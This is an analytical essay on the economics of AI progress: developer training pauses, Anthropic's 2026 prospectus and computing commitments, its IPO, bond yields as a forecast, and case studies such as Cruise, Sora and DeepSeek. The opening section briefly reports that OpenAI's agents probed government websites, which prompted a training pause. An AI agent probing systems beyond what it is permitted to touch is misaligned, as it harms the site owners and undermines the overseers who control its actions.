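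The AI Futures Project's dates assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, but in 2026 developers sometimes chose to go slower. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI says it paused part of its training for two weeks and held its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for longer, restarting it on August 28. Anthropic also paused some riskier training for several weeks. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI had again paused training of its latest models after its agents probed government websites, and would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

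The companies paused for safety reasons, although they could afford to continue. None of the forecasting models described here would have predicted these pauses, because each assumes that a developer trains an AI system once it can pay for it and has a reason to. A short pause affects a forecast much less than a lasting fall in investment does. If other developers keep working and chips keep improving, a month's pause should delay a milestone by at most about a month, while slower growth in compute delays each later milestone by more than the last.

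## What company accounts and capital markets show

Most forecasts of AI progress assume that developers can keep paying for more computing. Outsiders could not check this assumption against full accounts until October 26, 2026, when Anthropic became the first standalone developer of leading AI models to file a prospectus, its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). An American company must publish this document before it sells shares to the public.

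Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, about 14 times as much as a year earlier. Computing and infrastructure cost $8.95 billion, or 55% of revenue. A year earlier, they had cost twice its revenue. The operating loss, which leaves out most financing costs and gains, narrowed from $2.1 billion to $693 million.

The net loss for the same six months was $80.7 billion, of which $72.4 billion came from a change in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments. A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose an investor lends $1 billion and can convert the loan into shares now worth $1 billion. If the share price doubles, the note is worth $2 billion, and the company has to record a $1 billion loss without paying anything. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026) shows that this charge grew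 from $1 billion in 2023 to $34.3 billion in 2025 as Anthropic's valuation rose. The charge takes no money away from chips or research, but it does reflect a loss to other shareholders, who own less of the company than if Anthropic had sold those shares later at a higher price.

Anthropic's cash flow gives a better idea of what it could afford. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's operations generated $3.9 billion in cash in the first half of 2026, after using $1.5 billion a year earlier. The $3.9 billion excludes capital expenditure. Goldman Sachs expects Anthropic's first full year of positive free cash flow to be 2030, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut*.

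### What the computing was for

Serving paying customers took $2.4 billion of the $8.95 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that free use of Anthropic's Claude models took at most another $640 million, which leaves at least $5.9 billion for training, research and the company's own use of Claude. After the cost of serving customers, Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue, up from 12 cents a year earlier. After also paying for marketing and the fees of cloud companies that resell Claude, it kept 66 cents.

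Customers were therefore paying much more than it cost to run the finished models, and the surplus covered most of the research. Anthropic could have reported a large profit by stopping research, but probably not for long. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI. If so, Anthropic's research is partly a cost of keeping its existing customers.

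Anthropic's accounts don't show how it divides research computing among projects. An investor can't tell from them how much went to work with an obvious buyer, how much went to problems without one, or which proposals the company turned down. Although the accounts are good evidence of whether Anthropic can pay for more computing, an investor can learn little from them about whether expected revenue decides what its researchers attempt.

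Anthropic updated its accounts on November 2 with third-quarter results. In the next table, the computing costs for the first two quarters are inferred from a ratio in the prospectus.

| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Computing and infrastructure | about $3.4 billion | about $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
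| Revenue per dollar of computing | $1.40 | $2.08 | $1.72 |
| Operating result | −$1.7 billion | +$1.0 billion | −$0.6 billion |

Anthropic spent more on computing in the third quarter than in the whole first half. About $5 billion of this was for capacity rented at short notice, which costs much more per unit than capacity under its long contracts. A program that matches employees' donations added another $2 billion in non-cash expenses. Excluding that charge and stock-based pay, operating profit was 15% of revenue, down from 19% in the second quarter (Nolan, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026).

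Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so it did not lack money when it paid those high rents. It usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and it had booked too little. This fits Epoch AI's argument that construction times limit the growth of computing power even when a developer has the money.

Anthropic also cut list prices and offered discounts, which reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Customers can now solve some problems for less money, but each task brings in less revenue, so Anthropic will have less to spend on its next model unless usage grows enough to compensate.

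### How much computing Anthropic has promised to buy

Published totals of Anthropic's commitments range from just over $500 billion to about $900 billion, mostly because they include different things. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) traces the lowest total to a September Reuters report based on an earlier confidential draft of the prospectus. MarketWatch and Tom's Hardware later added up the deals that Anthropic named in October. Anthropic published its own total only in November and raised it slightly a week later, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

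| Total | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| At least $518 billion | September 29 | Expected spending over ten years, about 80% of it payable regardless of use |
| $782–807 billion | Late October | Named deals, including maximum amounts and $145–170 billion with no fixed price |
| $895.4 billion | November 2 | All signed purchases and leases, but nothing without a fixed price |
| $900.9 billion | November 10 | The same, updated |

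The second total can't simply be subtracted from the third. The named deals with fixed prices total about $637 billion, or $644 billion after Anthropic increased its commitment to Google. The remaining $250 billion or so presumably comes from agreements that the October prospectus did not describe or that Anthropic signed later. The open-ended deals, for Google's chips and AMD's, could add another $150–175 billion, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026), which would bring the overall total to more than $1 trillion.

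Anthropic might pay much less. According to *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026), a note by the investment firm AdValorem, about $213.8 billion of the total can be terminated or depends on conditions not yet met. The agreement with SpaceXAI, for example, could cost up to $120.5 billion, but either side can end it on 90 days' notice from early 2027. By contrast, Anthropic has to pay Amazon and Google their minimum amounts even if it leaves the chips idle.

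About half of the money is due by the end of 2030 and the rest by 2045. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) puts the first part at $447.5 billion, an average of $105 billion a year from October 2026. In the third quarter, Anthropic's costs other than computing were about 45% of revenue, which left 55% for computing. At those proportions, it would need about $190 billion a year in revenue to break even. If the other costs fell to 35% of revenue, it would need about $160 billion.

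Anthropic's annualized revenue was $81 billion at the end of October. It would pass $190 billion in about 15 months if it doubled every year, and in half that time if it quadrupled every year. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Understanding AI, 2026) similarly concludes that yearly revenue has to grow to hundreds of billions of dollars. It suggests that this will be easy if recent growth continues and hard if demand for products like Claude Code is nearly saturated.

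Anthropic's customers have promised very little in return. Most can cut their use or leave with little or no notice, and at the end of June Anthropic had only about $10.8 billion of contracted work still to deliver (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said early in 2026 that a company in this position could go bankrupt if it planned for tenfold revenue growth in a year and got fivefold. Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, a pace that would multiply it about 4.7-fold in a year. The company had enough cash to survive growth at that rate, and it may have planned for slower growth by then.

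### A break-even calculation

The accounts of a company that rents its computing don't show whether the chips themselves are a good investment. Suppose a company spends $100 billion on chips and a data center, uses them for five years and then has nothing left to sell. It sells AI services directly, and after electricity, staff and other running costs it keeps half of its revenue. Its investors want a return of 10% a year. The amount it has to keep each year is

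yearly earnings = K × r / (1 − (1 + r)^(−L))

where K is the investment, r the required return and L the life of the equipment in years. This gives $26.4 billion, so the company needs revenue of about $53 billion a year.

The company would report a profit well before that point. Accountants would usually spread the $100 billion evenly over the five years, which makes depreciation $20 billion a year, and revenue of just over $40 billion would cover it. With revenue between $40 billion and $53 billion, the company would make a profit, but its investors would have earned more by investing elsewhere.

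| Change to the example | Revenue needed per year |
|---|---|
| None | $53 billion |
| Equipment lasts eight years | $37 billion |
| Equipment lasts three years | $80 billion |
| Investors want 15% | $60 billion |
| Company keeps 30% of revenue | $88 billion |
| No customers in the first year | $69 billion in each of the other four |
| Revenue falls 28% a year as newer chips appear | $86 billion in the first year, $23 billion in the fifth |

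The last row uses the depreciation rate that Cottier and colleagues assumed for chips. This rate may be the most realistic for equipment that competes with newer chips, although H100 rental prices rose in early 2026 because computing power was scarce.

The same formula gives the most that investors should spend for a given stream of revenue. If they raise their required return from 10% to 15%, that amount falls by about 12%. If they decide that chips last three years instead of five, it falls by about a third. The life of the equipment and the profit on each sale therefore matter more than a moderate rise in the cost of capital. A lender's refusal to lend at all has a much larger effect, but only on developers without their own cash.

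### OpenAI and the hyperscalers

OpenAI has not published a prospectus, and reports of its revenue conflict. On September 29, Axios reported in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, citing unnamed sources, that the company was already close to $70 billion. In October, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), a source told Reuters that OpenAI had given investors a figure of $50 billion and a projection of $70 billion by the end of the year. The Axios figure may have been the projection, or the two reports may have counted different kinds of income. Until OpenAI publishes audited accounts, any forecast based on its revenue starts with an error of about 40%.

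OpenAI's plans for computing are at least as ambitious as Anthropic's. Sam Altman wrote in November 2025 that OpenAI had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years, or an average of $175 billion a year. That yearly average is between 2.5 and 3.5 times OpenAI's revenue, depending on which of the two reports is used. OpenAI may have changed these plans since, and outsiders can't tell how much of the total it could cancel.

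Much of the money behind both companies comes from hyperscalers, which can use their older businesses to pay for it, but even their cash is limited. Amazon's operations generated $130.7 billion in cash in the twelve months to September 2025, but only $14.8 billion was left after capital expenditure, down from $47.7 billion a year earlier. A company in that position can't expand its data centers much faster than its sales unless it borrows or cuts other spending. In late October 2026, Meta was trying to raise as much as $95 billion.

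Amazon and Google are both suppliers to Anthropic and investors in it. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in the company and may add $15 billion, while Google has invested about $23 billion and may add $20 billion. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon and $121 billion with Google. Critics call such deals circular. An investor that also sells the chips can profit from the sale even if the shares do badly, so a supplier's investment is weaker evidence that Anthropic will succeed than the same sum from an investor that sells it nothing.

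Lenders pay for some of the chips without lending to Anthropic. A company set up for the purpose borrows money, buys chips and rents them to Anthropic, and the chip designer Broadcom guarantees much of the debt. The first of these deals raised $35 billion, and Broadcom announced another worth $63 billion on the day Anthropic filed its prospectus. Anthropic's own debt was only $6.2 billion at the end of June, which greatly understates how much its expansion relied on credit. It had also signed leases worth $321 billion that had not yet begun, up from about $50 billion in December.

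### The autumn of 2026

Investors became more cautious just as Anthropic was preparing to sell its shares. Share prices of companies that supply chips and data centers fell during October, and faster near the end of the month after disappointing results from Amazon, Alphabet and Intel. On November 5 the Nasdaq 100, an index of large, mostly technology companies, fell 6.4%.

Estimates of Anthropic's value fell too. The Paypers reports that prospective buyers were willing to consider valuations of up to $2 trillion in early October, $1.4–1.5 trillion after the company briefed them on its finances later that month, and $1.2–1.3 trillion after the market fell on November 5. Anthropic's long-term prospects can hardly have changed by that much in five weeks. Some of the drop reflected news that the company's growth had slowed, but the November decline seems to have followed the market.

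Politics also contributed to the fall in share prices. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Updates IPO Filing As Investors Push For Lower Valuation*, investors who wanted a lower price cited the backlash against data centers, volatile markets and doubts about how soon hyperscalers would profit from AI. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) also reports concern about the industry's debts and about a possible crackdown led by Democrats after the midterm elections. If a state or town blocks a data center, the developer may be unable to expand however cheaply it can borrow, so political opposition could delay AI even if investors remained enthusiastic. These reports don't show how much of the fall political opposition caused.

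Strong demand for Anthropic's initial public offering let the company raise its share price from a planned $70–78 to $83 and sell more shares than planned. The offering raised $81.3 billion, the most of any listing ever, including about $2 billion that went to the founders. Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and other business partners agreed to buy another $26 billion of shares. On November 19, the first day of trading, the shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, above the offering price, even though the Nasdaq index had fallen more than 11% since early October (WGCU, *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO*, 2026).

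At the closing price, Anthropic was worth $1.3 trillion, or $1.8 trillion including shares it may still have to issue to employees and others. The company itself received about $105 billion before fees. Added to its existing cash, that is more than three times the $70.7 billion of commitments due by September 2027, but only about half of what is due by the end of 2030. Later growth in its computing power therefore still depends on revenue or more money from investors.

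The listing shows that one very large AI company could still raise money during a bad autumn. A smaller developer, or one that needed loans, may have found money much harder to get. Strong demand for the shares also doesn't mean that the buyers were right. CBS News cites a study by the financial firm Truist of 32 of the largest listings ever, in which more than half of the stocks fell by at least 50% at some point in their first year. A share price combines investors' guesses about how capable AI will become, how much of the value one company will keep and how long governments will let it expand, and it's impossible to tell from the price alone which guess has changed.

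### Interest rates as a forecast

The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued in *AGI and the EMH* (2023) that bond prices might reveal expectations about AI as a whole, which one company's shares can't. People have less reason to save now if they expect to be much richer in the future, or if they expect AI to kill everyone. Borrowers then have to offer them a higher interest rate, so either expectation should raise long-term real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation.

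A standard formula for the first effect is

r = ρ + θg

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is how strongly people prefer to consume now, g is the growth of consumption, and θ is how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If ρ is 1%, θ is 1 and consumption grows 2% a year, the interest rate should be about 3%. If consumption grew 30% a year, it should be 31%. In January 2023, thirty-year American government bonds with protection against inflation yielded only about 1.5%. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI within thirty years.

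The conclusion is convincing if it means that investors did not consider transformative AI very likely, but less convincing if it means that they had dismissed it. Suppose investors think growth will stay at 2% unless it jumps to 30% after fifteen years, which they give some chance. With the values of ρ and θ above, the yield on a thirty-year bond would be as follows.

| Chance of the jump in growth | Thirty-year real yield |
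|---|---|
| None | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 10.3% |

A 10% chance of growth that makes people enormously rich barely changes a long-term bond's yield, because the bond's payment would matter very little to them. The bond's price depends almost entirely on what it is worth if growth stays normal. A 10% chance of extinction before the bond matures has nearly the same effect, because nobody would be there to collect the money. Inflation risk, government borrowing and central banks can move long-term yields by a third of a percentage point, so a 10% chance of either outcome would be hard to detect.

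The formula also assumes that bond buyers expect to share in the growth. If workers expect AI to take their jobs, they may save more, which would push interest rates down while output rises. Investors who think the market is wrong may also not correct it. Someone sure that rates will rise can take out a cheap thirty-year loan and spend or invest the money now, but few people can borrow much on those terms. A professional investor who bets against bonds could lose clients for years before other investors change their minds.

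In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi examined how American bond yields changed around the releases of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term yields on ordinary government bonds, inflation-protected government bonds and corporate bonds fell after a release and stayed lower for weeks.

Yields fell, but they should have risen if AI progress made investors expect faster growth or extinction. In Andrews and Farboodi's simple model, the fall means that investors came to expect slower consumption growth, or thought extreme outcomes, good or bad, had become less likely. A release may have reassured people who feared something more dangerous and disappointed people who had hoped for more.

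That makes it difficult to infer a date from the result. Yields react only to the part of a release that investors didn't expect, so they could fall after a model that was impressive but slightly worse than expected. Those two years also had few major releases. Tracking yields for longer after each release allows more unrelated economic news to affect the result, but a one-day change might miss the reactions of investors who took longer to understand the new model.

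Low interest rates are consistent with Anthropic's high share price. World output was about $118 trillion in 2025, according to the World Bank figure in Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). Anthropic would need $190 billion a year to cover its commitments, which is less than 0.2% of that output. The company could earn that much by taking over a small part of the world's office work, which would hardly affect economic growth or the demand for bonds.

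## Case studies of what was funded, dropped or done with less

Company accounts show how much an AI developer can spend, but not how it chooses between projects. One theory is that developers work first on problems whose solutions many people would pay for. Another is that scientists pursue the ideas that existing chips happen to run well.

### Research and market size

The best evidence that research follows the market comes from medicine. Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, modeled companies that compete to make the best drug for a disease. In their model,

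new drugs per year = δ × π − r

where π is the yearly profit from having the best drug, δ is the average number of new drugs per dollar of research, and r is the interest rate. If the result is negative, nobody does any research.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new drug takes $10 billion of research on average and the interest rate is 10%. A disease gets no research if its best drug would make a profit of $500 million a year. If the profit would be $2 billion a year, the disease gets a new drug about every ten years, and at $4 billion it gets one about every three years. Halving the cost of research has the same effect as doubling the profit, so the $500 million disease would attract research if the average research cost of a new drug fell below $5 billion.

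Acemoglu and Linn used changes in the American population to test whether a larger potential market leads to more new drugs. Comparing sales with the number of new drugs would not have shown this, because a good drug creates its own market. As the baby boomers aged, the potential market shrank for drugs used by young people and grew for drugs used by the middle-aged. When the potential market for a type of drug grew by 1%, companies introduced about 4% more new drugs of that type, not counting generic copies. Actual sales also rose by about 4%, so innovation was roughly proportional to sales.

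Other studies find weaker effects. Dubois, De Mouzon and colleagues, in *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, estimated that a 1% larger potential market brings only about 0.25% more new drugs, so doubling the market would add about 19%. Byrski, Gaessler and Higgins, in *Market Size and Research Evidence from the Pharmaceutical Industry*, studied scientific research instead of finished drugs and found no response to market size in the ten years after Medicare, the American health program for older people, began to cover prescriptions.

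If AI is similar to drug development, the number of potential customers should affect product development more than basic research. But a drug usually treats one disease, while a developer can sell the same language model to programmers, lawyers and students. Some problems with few customers may therefore get solved as a side effect of work for bigger markets.

### The hardware lottery

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) uses its title as a term for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Its main example is neural networks. Researchers had most of the necessary methods by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were badly suited to the huge numbers of simple multiplications they need. Graphics chips do many of these at once. In 2012, a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network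 that could recognize cats. A year later, another team solved the same task with two cores and four graphics chips.

AlexNet also depended on ImageNet's labeled photographs, so hardware was not the only obstacle. The hardware lottery is also hard to separate from market size. Hooker estimates that developing a new chip costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years. A chip that costs $50 million to develop and halves the cost of some computation saves money only if its users would otherwise spend more than $100 million on that computation. Researchers with a new idea and a small budget therefore have to use chips designed for another purpose.

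One such idea was the capsule network, a design for recognizing images meant to keep better track of how the parts of an object fit together. It ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on chips built for standard neural networks. Hooker doesn't claim that capsule networks would have succeeded on other hardware, and she admits such questions are hard to answer.

*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) suggests that chips optimized for Transformers could hold back text diffusion, a method that drafts a whole passage and refines it instead of writing one token at a time. This example now looks weak because in 2025 the startup Inception Labs reported that its diffusion model, Mercury, wrote more than 1,000 tokens a second on ordinary H100 chips. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) advises researchers to develop algorithms for new kinds of hardware before it is widely available, partly to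 show chipmakers that a market exists. That may work for an idea that needs a small change to existing chips, but few university groups could wait years for an entirely new design.

### Coding and mathematics

Both theories predict that AI companies would work hard on coding. Programmers are expensive, so their employers will pay for tools that save time, and coding models run on the same chips as other language models. Automatic tests also make code easy to check, so companies can train a model on its own successful attempts, as with the ARC puzzles.

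Anthropic concentrated on coding early. In October 2024 it released an upgrade of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that solved 49% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, up from 33%. When it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, Anthropic said it had put somewhat less effort into competition problems in mathematics and computer science and more into the tasks that businesses use language models for. On the same day it previewed Claude Code, an agent that can edit and run a customer's programs. A year later, Claude Code's annualized revenue was more than $2.5 billion.

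The sales then helped pay for more training, and Anthropic's engineers used the product to build its successors. This fits the market-size theory well, but Anthropic might also have chosen coding because automatic tests made training easier or because better coding would speed up its own research. From the outside, we can't tell how much each reason mattered.

Mathematics helps separate these reasons, because proofs and calculations are also fairly easy to check. Few people pay for new theorems, but AI companies work on mathematics anyway. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported that their models had reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. The companies have also moved on to research problems, and by September 2026 GPT-6 Astra could solve a few open Erdős problems.

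Publicity is probably part of the motive, as it was for IBM in chess. But work on mathematics can also pay indirectly, as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve showed in 2025. Language models write programs, an automatic test scores them, and the models then try to improve the best ones. DeepMind tried the system on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer in about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. It also found a better way to schedule work in Google's data centers, which recovered 0.7% of the company's computing capacity on average. For a company that spends $50 billion a year on computing (an invented figure), recovering 0.7% would be worth $350 million a year.

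Companies' funding of work on mathematics is therefore evidence against a strict version of the market-size theory, in which companies fund only problems that customers will pay to solve. It doesn't show that they would fund a problem that brings neither publicity nor useful methods.

### Cruise and Waymo

General Motors (GM) bought the self-driving car company Cruise in 2016 and stopped funding its robotaxis on December 10, 2024. GM (2024) cited increasing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business. It expected to save more than $1 billion a year by combining Cruise with its own engineering teams, which would work on driver assistance and eventually on self-driving cars for private owners.

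Cruise had lost more than $10 billion since 2016 and earned less than $500 million in revenue, according to Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled*. It is unclear how much of the money Cruise lost was GM's. Silicon UK cites company filings for a total investment of $2.4 billion, while Reuters' *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business* (2024) gives a figure of more than $10 billion. Cruise also had outside investors, and the two reports may count different things.

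The technology had worked well enough for Cruise to carry paying passengers in San Francisco without a driver. But in October 2023, one of its cars hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permit to operate without drivers. GM didn't mention the accident in its announcement, although it must have made the business more expensive and delayed any profit. Such a safety failure is hard to classify as purely technical or purely financial, because more engineering and testing might have fixed it, but GM no longer wanted to pay for them.

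Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, was expanding into more cities as GM pulled out, according to Transport Topics' *GM to Wind Down Robotaxi Operations Championed by CEO Barra*. It had raised $5.6 billion in October 2024, when it was providing more than 150,000 paid rides a week, and it raised another $16 billion in February 2026. So robotaxis were technically possible when GM gave up, and some investors thought they were worth the cost.

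A rough calculation shows why GM might still have been right to stop. Suppose each ride leaves $5 after the cost of the car, electricity, cleaning and remote staff. Covering $1 billion a year of development would take 200 million rides a year, or almost 4 million a week, about 25 times as many as Waymo was providing. GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, told analysts that running and growing a robotaxi business would take "quite a bit of capital", according to RetailWire's *General Motors Abandons Cruise Robotaxi Plans* (2024).

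GM also had a cheaper way to earn money from self-driving research. It already offered Super Cruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, on more than 20 models. It also expected to enter the robotaxi market behind Waymo. In Acemoglu and Linn's model, all the profit goes to the company with the best product. In the taxi market, other companies can earn some profit too, but a company that expects to come second still has less reason to invest, even when the whole market is large.

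### Sora

OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) described the company's new video generator as more realistic and physically accurate than earlier ones. The app released with it reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had, but downloads had fallen 45% by January 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). OpenAI announced in March that it would end the product. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* lists closing dates of April 26 for the app and September 24 for the service that let other companies build on the model.

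Estimates of Sora's daily cost range from about $1 million to $15 million. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports the lower figure and says that Sora's users fell from about a million to 500,000. Sacra's *Why Sora failed* gives the higher figure and puts the cost of each ten-second clip at about $1.30. At $1.30 a clip, $15 million would pay for 11.5 million clips a day, or more than 11 for each of a million users. $1 million would pay for about 770,000 clips, or one and a half for each of 500,000 users. The lower estimate seems more likely, at least for the months after the initial surge in use.

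Sacra also estimates that each clip took about 40 minutes on a graphics chip. If so, 770,000 clips a day would keep about 21,000 chips busy around the clock. In *Slopped Out*, Tangermann relays the Journal's finding that OpenAI closed Sora mainly to free computing power for coding and business products, not because of its bills or copyright problems. The Decoder adds that competition from Anthropic pushed OpenAI toward this shift.

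A loss of $1 million a day comes to $365 million a year, which OpenAI could afford. OpenAI also gave up a deal in which Disney would have licensed more than 200 characters and invested $1 billion, enough to cover Sora's losses for more than two and a half years. *Is The AI Bubble Bursting?* (Rahul M, 2026) reports that Disney was to get its stake through stock warrants instead of cash, so OpenAI may have given up less than it appears. When chips are scarce, a product has to earn more per chip than the best alternative, so even a profitable video service could have lost its chips to coding.

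The cost of future research also affected OpenAI's decision. According to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, the Sora team had proposed training another video model, and OpenAI decided to leave video generation altogether when it saw the price. Low demand and high cost, rather than technical failure, therefore both contributed to Sora's closure. We can't tell whether OpenAI would have kept Sora if its users had stayed.

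Xataka's *Hace siete meses, OpenAI mató su IA de generación de vídeo* reports that AI video apps, led by Chinese ones, have grown very quickly since Sora closed. In October 2026, OpenAI was discussing a deal to give a film-making startup access to Sora. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Video Model Sora Could Get a Second Act* (2026), the startup's founders include Jeffrey Katzenberg, a former head of Disney's film studio, and Bill Peebles, who had led research on Sora. Infobae's *Hollywood sería el próximo destino de Sora* (2026) reports that OpenAI would receive a share of the startup, but that the deal was not yet agreed. Film studios may pay far more for a useful clip than hobbyists would, so the same model could be practical for studios but not for hobbyists.

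OpenAI had also planned to use the Sora team's work to train robots. Sostav's *OpenAI реорганизовала подразделение робототехники и перевела сотрудников в другие отделы*, citing Fortune, reports that general models such as GPT-6 Astra later proved able to control robots directly. OpenAI then moved its robotics researchers into its main research group. A problem can still be solved after its dedicated budget ends if general models work well enough.

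### DeepSeek and the export controls

In October 2022 the United States banned sales of Nvidia's best AI chips to China. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the banned H100 that exchanges data with other chips at less than half the speed. A year later the government banned the H800 too. The Chinese company DeepSeek had already bought some H800s, and in December 2024 it used them to produce V3, a language model that performed about as well as leading American models on many tests.

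Many news stories gave the cost of V3 as $5.6 million. DeepSeek got this number by multiplying 2.79 million hours of chip use by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The number leaves out salaries. It also leaves out earlier research and experiments, as DeepSeek says in its technical report.

| What the figure covers | Amount |
|---|---|
| V3's final training run, at an assumed rent | $5.6 million |
| Further training to turn V3 into the reasoning model R1 | $294,000 |
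| Buying the 2,048 chips that trained V3, at $30,000 each | about $60 million |
| All servers bought by DeepSeek and its parent hedge fund, as estimated by SemiAnalysis | about $1.6 billion |

V3 still took relatively little compute to train, about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or roughly a sixth of what GPT-4 used. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released five months before V3, took 11 times as many chip-hours.

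Most of the saving came from a design called a *mixture of experts*, which uses only part of the network to process each token. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take less time and memory than the usual 16-bit ones. It also compressed the model's record of earlier text.

Some of DeepSeek's methods compensated for the H800's slow connections between chips. Its engineers reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for communication, arranged the work so that chips could calculate while data was moving, and limited each token to experts on at most four machines. Scarcity probably encouraged these changes, but it can't explain the mixture of experts, which Google researchers had used in large language models years earlier, when they had plenty of chips.

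Ordinary progress may account for much of the result. If the computation needed for a given performance falls to a third each year, it would have fallen to about one-seventh in the 21 months between GPT-4's release and V3's. V3 used about one-sixth as much computation as GPT-4 and was a better model, so DeepSeek did somewhat better than the trend. Anthropic's Dario Amodei made a similar argument in January 2025, but he supported the export controls and ran a competing company.

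DeepSeek saw the shortage as a handicap. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. He estimated that Chinese developers needed up to four times as much computation as the best foreign ones to get the same result, because their training methods and use of data were less efficient. A year later, in its report on V3.2, DeepSeek wrote that the model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because it was trained with less compute. The company planned to fix this with larger training runs.

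### The lag of open-weight models

DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so one possible measure of the chip shortage's effect is how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI's 2026 estimate of this lag is about four months. If the leading developers increase their training compute fivefold each year and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, their effective compute grows 15-fold a year. A developer with equally good methods but a tenth of the chips would then be about ten months behind. A four-month lag corresponds to only a 2.5-fold difference in effective compute.

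This doesn't mean that Chinese developers have 40% as many chips as American ones. A follower can shorten the lag without adding chips by copying published methods and training on a stronger model's answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of training on Claude's answers. Developers may also tune their models to the tests Epoch AI uses, which would make the lag look shorter than it is for customers.

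Factors other than chip scarcity also affect how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Some open-weight models come from American and European companies that can buy any chip they can afford, and a company may keep its best model closed for commercial reasons. Closed developers also hold finished models back for testing, so the lag between release dates may differ from the lag in ability. Even a perfect measurement of the lag would leave out some harms of scarcity, such as experiments that DeepSeek never ran and customers it could not serve.

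### Research at universities

Universities have a much more severe shortage of computing power than companies do. *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) found that companies produced 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. By then the average company model was 29 times as large as the average university model.

*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2024) found that purely academic teams had become less common in research that needs a lot of computing, especially research on large general models. More of these teams were studying or adapting open models that companies had already trained. This is consistent with cost affecting which problems people choose, but many academics also left for company jobs, and the students who stayed may have had different interests.

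A university group can still train a small model from scratch. In *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), Khandelwal and colleagues reproduced the training of Pythia-1B, a model with a billion parameters, on four A100 chips in 18 days. The original developers used 64 chips for three days, so the newer method needed less than half as many chip-days. But training Pythia-1B takes only about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, and the largest training runs now use roughly 500,000 times as much.

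Adapting an existing model is much cheaper than training one from scratch. In early 2025 a team led by Stanford researchers trained a reasoning model called s1 on only 1,000 example problems, which took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips. The model did better than OpenAI's o1-preview on some competition mathematics. But the team began with an open-weight model, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, that cost far more to train than a university could pay.

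Academics have also produced tools that the companies rely on. Princeton researchers led the creation of the original SWE-bench, the basis for the test Anthropic used to show its progress in coding. Stanford researchers developed FlashAttention, which reorders the calculations in a Transformer to suit the memory of graphics chips. It made Transformers, already the dominant method, even cheaper to run, so it may have strengthened the hardware lottery that Hooker describes. Academics did influential work despite having little computing power, but much of it helps people who have more.

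### How the choice of cases biases the evidence

A single case can refute a general claim. Waymo's progress rules out the explanation that GM left robotaxis because nobody could make them work, and Sora shows that a company can drop a working product it could afford to keep. But even many such cases can't show how often cost determines which problems get solved, because people choose which cases to report.

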